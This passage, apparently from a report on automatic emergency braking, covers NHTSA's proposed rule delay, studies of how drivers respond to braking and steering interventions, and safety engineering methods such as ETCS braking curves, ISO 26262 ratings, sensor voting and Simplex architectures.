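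The carmakers' proposal would hardly help, though. Slowing from 10 km/h to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 0.48 m, whatever the car's original speed. A car at 80 km/h covers that distance in about 0.02 s, so allowing contact at 10 km/h would delay braking by only that long. If the car waited until Seiniger's limit of 1 s to brake, it would hit the obstacle at 42 km/h. The early braking that carmakers object to therefore comes mainly from the test speed rather than the ban on contact.

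The Alliance also asked for lower test speeds. NHTSA refused because one car it tested in 2023 had already avoided contact in every test except three of five runs behind a braking vehicle, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. This result is good evidence that the technology can pass the tests, but it is no evidence about false interventions, because a car that intervenes so readily that it would be a nuisance in traffic can still do very well on the track.

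### The proposed delay

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had already left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed the two-year delay, which would also move the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

In 2024 the agency had cited the technology's rapid improvement as proof that carmakers could comply by 2029. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may vary and add a way to check that a car detects faults in its own AEB. The law firm Sidley had written before the proposal's release that it would ease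 the performance tests too.

Chase (2026), who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected the same day in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calling the delay unnecessary and opposing any weakening of the tests. Chase argued that NHTSA's 2024 rule originally gave carmakers over five years to comply, and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. Chase also found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving carmakers more time to make it work in ordinary cars.

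The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers can comply, because a car could meet the voluntary commitment by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph. The comparison with self-driving cars is also imperfect, since they usually have more sensors and control their own speed long before an emergency. But Chase is right that delay is harmful. NHTSA expects the rule to save hundreds of lives a year, and cars sold during the two extra years will stay on the road for well over a decade. The lost benefits could approach two years' worth, less whatever carmakers improve without the rule.

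The test results that NHTSA cites support a delay only on the ground that carmakers are not ready, because they measure missed interventions, not false ones. The agency is now asking the public for the data on false interventions that it criticised carmakers for not providing in 2024. Carmakers are best placed to supply these data. They could replay the same recordings of ordinary driving through their current software and through a version that passes the 80 km/h test, then report how many times each intervenes per million kilometres and how many of those interventions are false under a published rule.

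## What drivers do when the machine intervenes

Whether the driver or the machine should have final control depends partly on whether drivers cancel false interventions and leave correct ones alone, so even a complete count of false interventions would not settle the question. In the invented fleet described earlier, the value of the override depended on two guesses: that drivers would press the accelerator on purpose in half of the false interventions and by mistake in a tenth of the correct ones. Simulator experiments and recordings from real traffic give some idea of what drivers actually do.

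### Truck drivers in real emergencies

The most direct evidence comes from trucks. In *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025) examined tens of thousands of interventions that Volvo and Renault trucks had logged in France and Germany between 2019 and 2021. Two of the three researchers work for Volvo. Each log covers the 3 s before and 3 s after the truck began to brake by itself. The system can go through four steps: a steady red light, a flashing light with a sound, light braking, and emergency braking at more than 5 m/s².

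The driver was already braking in 77% of cases when the flashing warning came on. Emergency braking followed in only about 5% of cases, and in 98% of those the driver was already braking. Most of the time, then, the truck was adding force to braking the driver had already started, so it did not matter which of them had final authority.

Car drivers may behave differently. Schindler and colleagues cite Flannagan and colleagues' US field study of 2,000 cars, in which drivers were already slowing down in 33% of interventions and never braked in 48%. Pedal data can't show how many of the drivers who never braked were not looking.

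The truck researchers then examined 117 motorway cases in which the driver had not braked before the flashing warning, and 56 cases in which the driver had not braked before emergency braking began. In 59% of the 117, the driver reacted within half a second of the warning, which is too fast to be a response to it. These drivers had probably noticed the danger from something else, such as the earlier red light or the vehicle ahead growing larger. Of the 56 drivers in the emergency cases, 45 braked while the truck was braking, two braked afterwards and nine never did. Those nine are the most likely to have crashed without the system, unless they were counting on it to brake for them.

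In only three of the 117 cases, the driver pressed the accelerator again towards the end of the warning, possibly to override the system. The logs don't show whether those drivers were right to do so.

### A foot that stays on the accelerator

In another 31% of the 117 cases, the driver was pressing the accelerator when the warning came and kept pressing it. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues found the same habit in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, a simulator study by the parts maker Bosch and the University of Ulm. They filmed the feet of 24 people recruited from Bosch and a nearby university. They had told everyone that the car could intervene in dangerous situations, but it gave no warning when it did. As the driver set off from a junction, a police car crossed at high speed, and the driver's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it.

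Most drivers kept pressing the accelerator throughout the intervention. Half heard only a beep and showed no distinct reaction apart from an occasional "oh" or "oops". The other half heard a spoken explanation. Some of them lifted their foot off the accelerator when it began but then waited longer than the others before driving on, and one asked whether driving was allowed again.

On a second route, the car braked hard and turned left so that the driver, who was texting, would not miss a turning. This time drivers did resist, by steering against the car, braking or accelerating. They had much less reason to accept the manoeuvre, since missing the turning would at worst have meant a detour.

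Software that treated holding the pedal down as an override would have cancelled a correct intervention for most of the drivers at the junction. This supports counting only a further press as an override, as described earlier.

### When drivers have time to disagree

Emergency braking ends too quickly for drivers to form much of an opinion about it. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, a thesis from the Technical University of Munich, Karakaya (2024) tested what happens when drivers have several seconds. In a simulator, 56 people let a car drive itself at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while they did a task on a handheld screen. A broken-down vehicle appeared 200 m ahead, 9 s away. The car announced that it would stop, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder, and then did so without needing any help. Each person experienced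 both manoeuvres.

Half of the participants could intervene as they liked. For the other half, the software ignored the pedals. The steering wheel stayed connected, but changing the car's path required overcoming a strong opposing force.

| | Input allowed (28 drivers) | Pedals blocked (28 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened in at least one of the two stops | 20 | 16 |
| Intervened in both | 7 | 5 |
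| Accidents | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

Blocking did not significantly reduce the number of people who intervened, and four accidents are too few to show which arrangement was safer. Blocking only the pedals could make matters worse, though, because drivers who forced the car into the next lane met traffic coming up behind at 108 km/h and could neither accelerate nor brake to avoid it. Karakaya concludes that a carmaker who wants to shut the driver out has to disconnect the wheel as well as the pedals, which requires electronic steering, but the experiment did not test this arrangement.

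The drivers' main reason for intervening was that they disagreed with the manoeuvre (67%), while only 13% said they did not trust the automation. Nearly all of them wanted to pass the obstacle on the left, and a later experiment partly supports that preference. Karakaya had 35 people drive near a car that made these manoeuvres. They coped best when it stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left as an intervening driver would, and worst when it stopped in its own lane. Drivers who overrode the stop in the lane were therefore overriding the manoeuvre that was hardest on the traffic behind, but they carried out their own manoeuvre badly because they often failed to notice cars approaching from the rear.

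In a further simulator study with 36 people, a windscreen display marked the obstacle and the car's planned path, and one version also recommended what to do. The recommendation did not stop people from intervening, but when there was traffic in the next lane, the share of intervening drivers who went left anyway fell from 70% to 21%.

### Soft and hard steering protection

In the Munich experiment, both the driver and the car had a reasonable plan. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have studied cases in which the driver is plainly wrong because another vehicle is in the lane they are moving into. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning sound, a soft system that made the steering wheel heavier, and a hard system that cancelled the driver's steering. The hard system prevented collisions better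 than the soft one, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two.

That advantage depends on what the machine can detect. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh first tested 48 drivers with a system that could detect only a car in the blind spot. It could not detect some of the other dangers, such as a fast car approaching from behind or a vehicle ahead that stopped suddenly just after the lane change had been abandoned. Drivers with the soft system collided in 39 of 96 cases and drivers with the hard system in 43. All the drivers had assumed the system was completely reliable.

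In a second experiment, the system could detect every hazard. Forty new drivers, ten in each group, produced these results:

| Help with steering | Collisions in 40 dangerous lane changes |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft | 10 |
| Adaptive: hard for the blind spot, soft elsewhere | 5 |
| Hard | 0 |

Zero collisions in 40 lane changes is impressive, but a true collision rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with that result even if the lane changes had been independent. Each driver made four, so they were not independent and the uncertainty is greater. Muslim and Itoh also report that the adaptive system was significantly better than the soft one, but the difference between five collisions and ten could easily be due to chance.

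The soft system made the wheel resist with up to 9.6 newton-metres of torque. On the simulator's 38 cm wheel, that is about 51 newtons at the rim, almost exactly the maximum the UN steering rule allows for an emergency steering function. Even with that much resistance, a quarter of the dangerous lane changes ended in a collision. Soft intervention had some benefits that collision counts don't measure. In a related experiment, Muslim and Itoh, in *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, found that drivers reacted earlier and made fewer errors when the wheel resisted them than when the system cancelled their steering.

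The third experiment followed 42 drivers through four weekly sessions, the first without help and the other three with the adaptive system. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, give the collisions for each kind of hazard, out of 42:

| Where the other car was | Help | Week 1, no help | Week 2, after a short manual | Week 3, after a training manual | Week 4, after practical training |
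|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside, partly visible through the windscreen | Soft | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the blind spot | Hard | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly visible in the mirror | Soft | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Further back, approaching fast | Soft, and the car slows | 21 | 16 | 7 | 0 |

Soft protection is weakest in the situation in the last row. A fast car some way back looks harmless, so the driver assumes the lane is free, decides the stiff wheel is a mistake and steers against it. When the other car was partly visible, much lighter resistance was enough, probably because the driver looked again and saw the reason for it.

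Training and practice brought total collisions down from 26 in the second week to none in the fourth, but the study can't show how much each contributed. It had no group that practised without training, and participants faced the same four hazards every week. They also could not see or feel the collisions, so they had less to fear from pushing through an intervention than they would on a road.

### Rare interventions and constant help

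These experiments lasted hours at most, but owners use a protective system for years and might come to rely on it, take more risks or switch it off. Regulators in Japan were so concerned about reliance that carmakers there first introduced emergency braking to make collisions less severe, without promising to prevent them. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, argues that this concern applies much more to some systems than to others.

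Adaptive cruise control operates on every trip. A driver who repeatedly sees it work comes to trust it, and leaving the work to it gives the driver time to relax or look for a turning. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts so seldom that most drivers never see it work. It brakes for only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to make use of the attention saved, and if it fails the driver has no time to step in. Inagaki concludes that drivers are unlikely to risk their lives by relying on it.

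The argument is sound but incomplete, because it covers only the benefit during the intervention. If drivers look at their phones more often because the car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), they benefit throughout the journey. Data are needed to show whether many people do this.

In the 56 emergencies in the truck logs, the trucks had been following the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 0.92 s, well under half of what German law requires of trucks at such speeds. Schindler and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have accepted short gaps because they relied on automatic emergency braking (AEB). But the sample includes only drivers who ended up in an emergency, and people who follow closely get into more emergencies with or without AEB. They cite a fairer comparison, a field trial by Bao and colleagues with 18 truck drivers. The gap fell below 1 s in 15.9% of following episodes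 with collision warnings and 16.3% without them. The system in that trial only warned drivers, so the result may not apply to automatic braking.

Crash statistics are more reassuring. The 50% reduction found in the mileage-based PARTS study already accounts for any extra crashes caused by drivers with AEB following more closely. The benefit is therefore large despite any reliance on AEB, at least for crashes into the vehicle ahead.

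Anti-lock brakes, an older technology, did worse than automatic emergency braking (AEB). In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cabs had anti-lock brakes. Those cabs had about as many accidents as the others, and observers who did not know which cabs had the system recorded riskier driving in them, such as sharper cornering. Like AEB, anti-lock brakes rarely act, but drivers can feel their effect and deliberately exploit it by braking later or cornering harder. AEB offers no such everyday advantage, since few people would drive at a stationary car to test it.

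Continuous assistance changes behaviour more visibly. De Winter and colleagues reported that drivers in a simulator went faster with shared steering. Cars that drive themselves part of the time raise the same concern. Karakaya describes an experiment by Ichinose and colleagues in which drivers had to take over before roadworks. Three of the 14 drivers who knew that their car had an automatic safe stop crashed, compared with one of the 14 who did not know. The difference is in the direction that regulators fear, but it could easily be due to chance.

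Owners also seem more likely to switch off systems that intervene often than ones that rarely do. In 2017 IIHS reported on 983 vehicles that owners had brought to dealers for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping or lane-warning systems were on in only 51%. A system that beeps or tugs at the wheel on every trip has far more chances to annoy the driver. The 93% probably overstates how content people were with automatic braking, because many cars turn it back on at every start. Cars have also changed a great deal since the report.

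One bad experience might still be enough to put drivers off. Of Maurer and colleagues' 24 participants, 23 wanted the safety function in their own car, but 14 said they would stop using such technology after it had behaved erratically, and only two said they would carry on. Such opinions are also unstable, since only eight of the same people agreed when a questionnaire asked in general terms whether they would hand control to the car in critical situations. Statements about giving up control are therefore a weak guide to what people will accept once they have felt the system work.

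### What takeover studies can add

By far the largest body of research on drivers and automation concerns takeovers, in which a car that has been driving itself asks the person to resume. Its response times may not apply to AEB, because an emergency stop is so short. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) cites an average takeover time of 2.72 s across many studies, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 s. An emergency stop from 80 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 2.78 s, so a driver who took the average time to respond to AEB would respond just as the car came to rest.

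The average takeover time does not apply to a person who is already driving, because their hands and feet are in place and they are usually watching the road. Distraction probably slows that person too. Using a handheld device added 1.33 s to takeover times, and there is no obvious reason why a driver holding a phone would understand a sudden intervention any faster. People were about a second quicker the second time they took over, but AEB acts too rarely to give anyone that practice.

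The choice of control may matter in both settings. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025) had 30 drivers in a simulator take over with the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. The pedals were generally faster and safer, especially when two crashed cars appeared round a bend, and the button was slowest. Only ten people used each control in that emergency, but the result supports the UN approach of letting drivers cancel an intervention with the controls they are already using.

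### What the four views can take from this

In almost all the experiments, the danger was real and the machine was right, or at least safe, so an override could only do harm or make no difference. This limitation matters more than the experiments' size. The main exception is the experiment by George and colleagues, but its drivers expected failures. People who expect something to happen watch more closely than an owner in the third year of uneventful driving, and nobody gets hurt in a simulator. The estimate that drivers in the invented fleet cancelled half of the false interventions is therefore still a guess.

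The truck data mildly support letting drivers override the machine. Drivers seldom refused a warning, so allowing them to refuse would probably cause few deaths, as long as a foot resting on the pedal does not count as a refusal. The data also suggest that drivers would rarely override the machine when they needed to. In Karakaya's work, drivers made better decisions about overriding when the car showed them what was in the next lane.

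The second Tsukuba experiment, in which hard protection prevented every collision, gives the strongest support for letting the machine overrule the driver. In the first experiment, that advantage disappeared when the sensors missed much of the danger. A carmaker that lets the machine overrule the driver also has to let it control both the steering and the pedals, since a driver who can still steer but whose pedals don't respond may be worse off than one with full control.

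Correcting the driver's command seems to help more with how drivers feel and react than with preventing their mistakes. Drivers in the 83-person racing study felt more in control with small corrections, and drivers at Tsukuba reacted faster when the steering wheel resisted them. But a correction that the driver can overpower does little to stop a driver who is confident and mistaken.

The adaptive system was the closest these researchers came to testing run-time arbitration on people, because it chose between soft and hard protection according to the hazard. It performed no better than plain hard protection, and the maximum steering angle was largest in the first session with it, when drivers had only a short manual. Drivers did learn to work with it, which weakens the objection that nobody can learn a changing priority. But this took three weekly sessions with the system, two of which included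 half an hour of training, and few car buyers are likely to get as much.

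## How reliable a protective layer must be, and how that is shown

The hard steering protection at Tsukuba could be no more reliable than its sensors. How much authority a protective layer should have therefore depends on how rarely it fails and on what happens to the machine afterwards. If the layer can always bring the machine to a safe condition, it can make many mistakes without hurting anyone.

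### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter and stay in without causing harm. A train is usually safe standing still, because the signalling keeps other trains away, but a fire in a tunnel is an exception. A chemical plant can usually shut down, though it loses production. A car has no equally good option. If it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, everyone behind has to avoid it. The drivers in Karakaya's experiment coped worst with a car that stopped in its own lane. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its protective layer has to keep it flying.

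When a machine can stop safely, a protective layer can stop it whenever the evidence of danger is unclear. False interventions then waste time and money, and engineers can concentrate on preventing missed ones. When stopping is dangerous, false and missed interventions can both kill people, so designers have to limit what the layer is allowed to do or show that it rarely makes either error.

### A train that brakes when in doubt

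Automatic train protection has the kind of authority that carmakers avoid. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System (ETCS) uses it. The computer on the train receives the point beyond which the train may not go. Several times a second, it calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brakes came on now. As the train gets closer to that point without slowing enough, it passes a series of limits:

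| Limit | What happens when the train reaches it |
|---|---|
| Indication | The display tells the driver to start braking |
| Permitted speed | The display shows that the train is going too fast |
| Warning | A sound repeats the message |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | The computer applies the ordinary brakes |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brakes, whatever the driver does |

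The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It allows for the speed sensors reading too low and for the train continuing to accelerate until the brakes build up force. It also lowers the assumed braking rate using two factors, one for variation in brake performance on dry rails and one for the loss of grip on wet rails. Suppose a train can nominally brake at 1.0 m/s² and the two factors reduce this to 0.7 m/s². From 160 km/h, the calculated stopping distance rises from 988 m to 1,411 m, so the computer intervenes about 420 m earlier than it would at the nominal rate.

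That margin would be too large for a car. If the system assumed the same 30% reduction in deceleration, braking at 80 km/h would start at a time to collision of 1.98 s instead of 1.39 s, more than a second before the driver loses the chance to swerve. A train driver cannot swerve and has no legitimate reason to pass the stopping point without permission, so early braking interrupts almost nothing the driver is entitled to do.

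A train also stops when information is missing. According to the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, a train brakes automatically if it enters an ETCS line without accepting a permission to proceed, or if the trackside equipment uses an incompatible version of the system. This braking does not depend on anyone judging whether a collision is likely. Frequent emergency braking can damage both train and track, so some trains have the optional limit that applies the ordinary brakes first.

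A train sometimes has to pass its "end of authority" (EOA), the point it may not normally pass, for instance because a signal has failed. The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* sets out the procedure. The driver first needs an order from the signaller, who controls traffic on that stretch of line. The override button works only below a set speed, and its effect ends after a set time or distance. While using it, the driver is fully responsible for the train. A car driver cannot get this kind of authorisation during a false intervention, because there is no signaller and no time to ask.

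The safety target for the ETCS computer is no more than one dangerous failure per billion hours. The target covers failures to command the brakes when the information the computer has received calls for it. It does not cover the brakes themselves, and it sets no limit on false interventions, which a carmaker could not ignore.

### An insulin pump that stops for two hours

Stopping an insulin pump protects the patient from too much insulin, but this state is safe for only a few hours. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower glucose far enough to cause a seizure or coma, which is especially dangerous during sleep. Going without it for too long can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

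Some insulin pumps receive readings from a glucose sensor under the skin and can suspend delivery by themselves. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of dangerously low glucose in children and adolescents, the pump sounds an alarm and, if the patient ignores it, stops delivering insulin for up to two hours, then resumes. The patient does not have to confirm the suspension, so the system works even when the patient is asleep or unconscious.

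Medtronic, which makes such pumps, funded a randomised trial of this function. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, report on 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a preliminary two-week period. All used a pump with a glucose sensor for three months. For 121 of them, chosen at random, the pump also suspended insulin delivery when the sensor reading fell to a threshold, initially 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl).

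| Measure | With automatic suspension | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time episodes of low glucose per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an episode (depth × duration, in mg/dl × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Severe episodes, such as a seizure or coma | 0 | 4 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

With suspension, episodes of low glucose at night were 31.8% less frequent and, on average, 37.5% smaller. Multiplying the two effects suggests that total exposure to low glucose during the night fell by roughly 57%. Long-term glucose control was practically the same in both groups, so the suspensions did not noticeably raise patients' average glucose. All four severe episodes occurred in the group without suspension, but this is weaker evidence, because it would happen about 7% of the time even if suspension made no difference.

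The pumps suspended delivery about twice a day per patient, a rate that would be intolerable for AEB. Many suspensions were very short, probably because the patient responded to the alarm. In 1,438 night-time cases, nobody responded and the suspension ran for the full two hours. When insulin resumed, the average reading was 93 mg/dl, but a third of the readings were still below 70. Two hours later, only 4% were below 70, while 26% were above 200, which is high but not an emergency. The two-hour limit therefore restarted insulin for some patients before they had recovered, but it also prevents a sensor that falsely reads low from stopping insulin all night.

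Bergenstal and colleagues counted episodes with the same sensor that controlled the pump and did not check the sensor against another method, a weakness that also matters for cars. If a sensor read too high, the pump would not suspend insulin and the researchers would miss the episode. The sensors typically differed from blood tests by 13.6%, or about 10 mg/dl at the threshold. The count of severe episodes did not have this problem, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

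Later pumps suspend insulin delivery based on predicted glucose. One model does so when glucose is within 70 mg/dl of the patient's chosen lower limit and is predicted to come within 20 mg/dl of that limit over the next half hour. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave other support to three more. Carmakers have no comparable evidence for AEB, since nobody randomly assigns drivers to cars with and without it and follows them for months.

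### Limiting what a fault can do

Car engineers can't rely on stopping, so they ask how much harm a fault could cause and limit the layer's authority accordingly. Their main standard is ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. It has them rate each hazard, such as unintended braking, in three ways:

- Severity (S1 to S3): how badly the hazard could injure people.
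- Exposure (E1 to E4): how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability (C1 to C3): how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of people could avoid it, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design, checking and testing. The standard assigns the levels using a table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only the manufacturer's normal quality management.

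The ratings below are illustrations for a car on a busy motorway. They show how limiting the layer's strength can reduce the level.

| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking until the car stops | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Full braking for at most 1 s | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Braking at 3 m/s² for at most 1 s | 1 | 4 | 1 | Quality management |
| Steering that the driver cannot overpower | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
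| Steering that nearly every driver can overpower | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |

The time limit on braking has to hold even when the software that requests the braking is faulty. A carmaker can put the limit in the brake controller, which is simpler than the camera software and which engineers already develop to a high safety standard. If the camera software requests an endless emergency stop, the brake controller cuts it short. Like any time limit on braking, this can also cut short a stop that was needed.

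Controllability is the most doubtful of the ratings, because engineers usually have to judge it in a meeting. When a car brakes falsely, the driver behind often has to avoid the harm, despite having had no part in the decision to fit the system. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, add that the standard assumes a driver who is in control and aware of the situation. This assumption is less likely to hold as the car does more by itself. A steering fault that an attentive driver could easily overpower may warrant a controllability rating of 3 if the driver has been letting the car steer for half an hour.

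When the layer detects a fault in itself, it is usually switched off until someone repairs it. Being off with a warning light on is a safe state for AEB because the driver can still drive without it, although the moving car itself has no safe state.

### When nothing is broken

Most of the false interventions described earlier would not count as faults under ISO 26262. In Honda's example of the parked car beyond a bend, the program predicted the wrong path even though nothing was broken, so a more reliable computer would not prevent the mistake.

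ISO 21448 covers this kind of error, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Monkhouse and colleagues describe its 2019 forerunner, which the full standard replaced in 2022. Under the forerunner, engineers look for triggering events, which are conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, such as a steel plate on the road or low sun shining into the camera. They then assess the risk with much the same ratings as before. If the risk is too high, they can improve the software or restrict its use, for example by turning a function off in heavy rain.

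Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to find, so the standard also has engineers search for unknown hazards using tests, simulation and driving on public roads. Monkhouse and colleagues note that this process still relies on prior knowledge, field data and thought experiments. The possible triggering events in traffic have no clear limit because they include everything other people might do, so even a carmaker that can show it has searched well cannot show that it has found them all.

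### Two sensors, or three

A common way to reduce errors is to let several sensors vote. Suppose a sensor is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. It reports an obstacle in 1% of situations where there is none, and misses 1% of the real ones. Suppose also that different sensors make their mistakes independently. If the car brakes only when both of two sensors report an obstacle, a false intervention requires two simultaneous errors:

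0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But now either sensor can prevent a necessary intervention by missing the obstacle:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or 1.99%

Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle reverses the two figures. With three sensors, the car can follow the majority, which is wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The choice between these arrangements also depends on how rare emergencies are. The last column below assumes that one situation in 1,000 is an emergency and that a missed intervention is 50 times as harmful as a false one.

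| The car brakes when | False interventions | Missed interventions | Expected loss per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% | 10.5 |
| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.1 |
| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% | 19.9 |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes is much better than accepting either one. It misses more emergencies, and each miss is 50 times as harmful as braking for nothing, but only one situation in 1,000 is an emergency, so the car has far more chances to brake for nothing. If more than about 2% of situations were emergencies, accepting either sensor would be better.

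These results depend on the sensors making their mistakes independently. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as thick spray, all the sensors will be wrong together in 0.1% of situations. The rate of false interventions then rises from 0.01% to about 0.11% when two sensors must agree, and from 0.03% to 0.12% when two out of three must agree. Adding more sensors cannot bring either rate below 0.1%. A shared cause also defeated the voting on the Lufthansa A321, where two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one.

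Using different kinds of sensor helps. A steel plate that gives a strong radar echo looks flat to a camera, and low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But in most cars both sensors feed the same prediction software, and they cannot correct its errors. Three copies of Betschinske and Peters's program, for example, would all have made the same wrong prediction. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Synergistic Simplex* that duplicating software that learns from examples does not protect against errors in its design, so they favour backups that work differently.

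### A simple program guarding a complex one

The design they build on is called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's work, shows the design's three parts. A complex program does the normal work well but is less reliable. A simple fallback program does it less well but very reliably. A safety check decides which of the two controls the machine.

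The check has to switch control to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback can only brake, it needs enough road left to stop. Engineers then have to verify only the check, the fallback and the switch, because the machine stays safe whatever the complex program commands. A safety filter that acts at the last moment uses the same idea. So does ETCS, with the train driver in place of the complex program.

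The difficulty in a car is that the check needs to know where the obstacles are, and the best programs for recognising them are too complex to verify. An earlier design by Bansal's group, Perception Simplex, uses a simpler method that only has to detect that something is there. It works on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The method is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

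*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 m for *b*, the car is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 m. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and its brakes respond at once, it can stop within that distance from up to 79 km/h, so its guarantee holds only below that speed.

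The guarantee in Perception Simplex comes with false interventions. The system has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for something harmless beside the car's path. In Synergistic Simplex, the two layers exchange information to prevent such stops. The complex layer sends the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. The safety layer sends back the limits that a planned action would break, for instance by hitting an obstacle that the complex layer missed. The complex layer can then propose another action, and the safety layer brakes only if that action is also unsafe.

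Bansal and colleagues tested the exchange of lane information in a driving simulator. They made the complex layer miss an obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road, and ran each arrangement ten times.

| | Complex layer alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle near the car's lane: collisions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
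| Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With lane information, the car made fewer emergency stops and more often just released the accelerator. The increase from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. The car still took about 15 s to finish a route that the complex layer alone finished in 10.5 s.

The driving program in that simulator could not accept limits from outside, so the researchers tested the replanning in another simulator. The car got past a missed obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes early enough. No test has yet combined both exchanges in one car.

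The guarantee applies only when obstacles do not move towards the car, no sensor fails and the lane information is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, since it could drift into oncoming traffic. They also prove that the safety layer may use information from the complex layer only if it comes from a function independent of obstacle detection. Otherwise one fault could make both layers miss the same obstacle.

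Lane detection and obstacle detection may not be independent enough in practice. Neither uses the other's results, but both use the same camera and lidar, so glare or spray could upset them together. The safety layer might then detect an obstacle in the car's lane and place it in the next one. The paper gives a formula for the risk when both functions fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the probability that an unprotected obstacle error does, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer:

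without lane information: *f*₁

with lane information: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 56%. The paper calls the increase marginal, which is true only if such double failures are very rare or seldom mislead the safety layer. Sharing lane information still looks worthwhile because the stricter design so often stopped unnecessarily, but it reduces false interventions by accepting a higher risk of missed ones.

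### Proving a low rate by driving

When nobody can verify the software, a carmaker has to drive and count. The University of Illinois slides give the usual formula for the probability that a system runs without failure when failures occur at a constant rate. Applied to false interventions at a rate of *λ* per kilometre, the probability of driving *N* km without one is:

*e*^(−*λN*)

To find what a clean test drive has shown, we look for the rate that would have allowed such a drive only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *λN* = 3.0, so with 95% confidence:

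*λ* < 3/*N*

The rule applies to other kinds of evidence if *N* counts hours, emergencies or people:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
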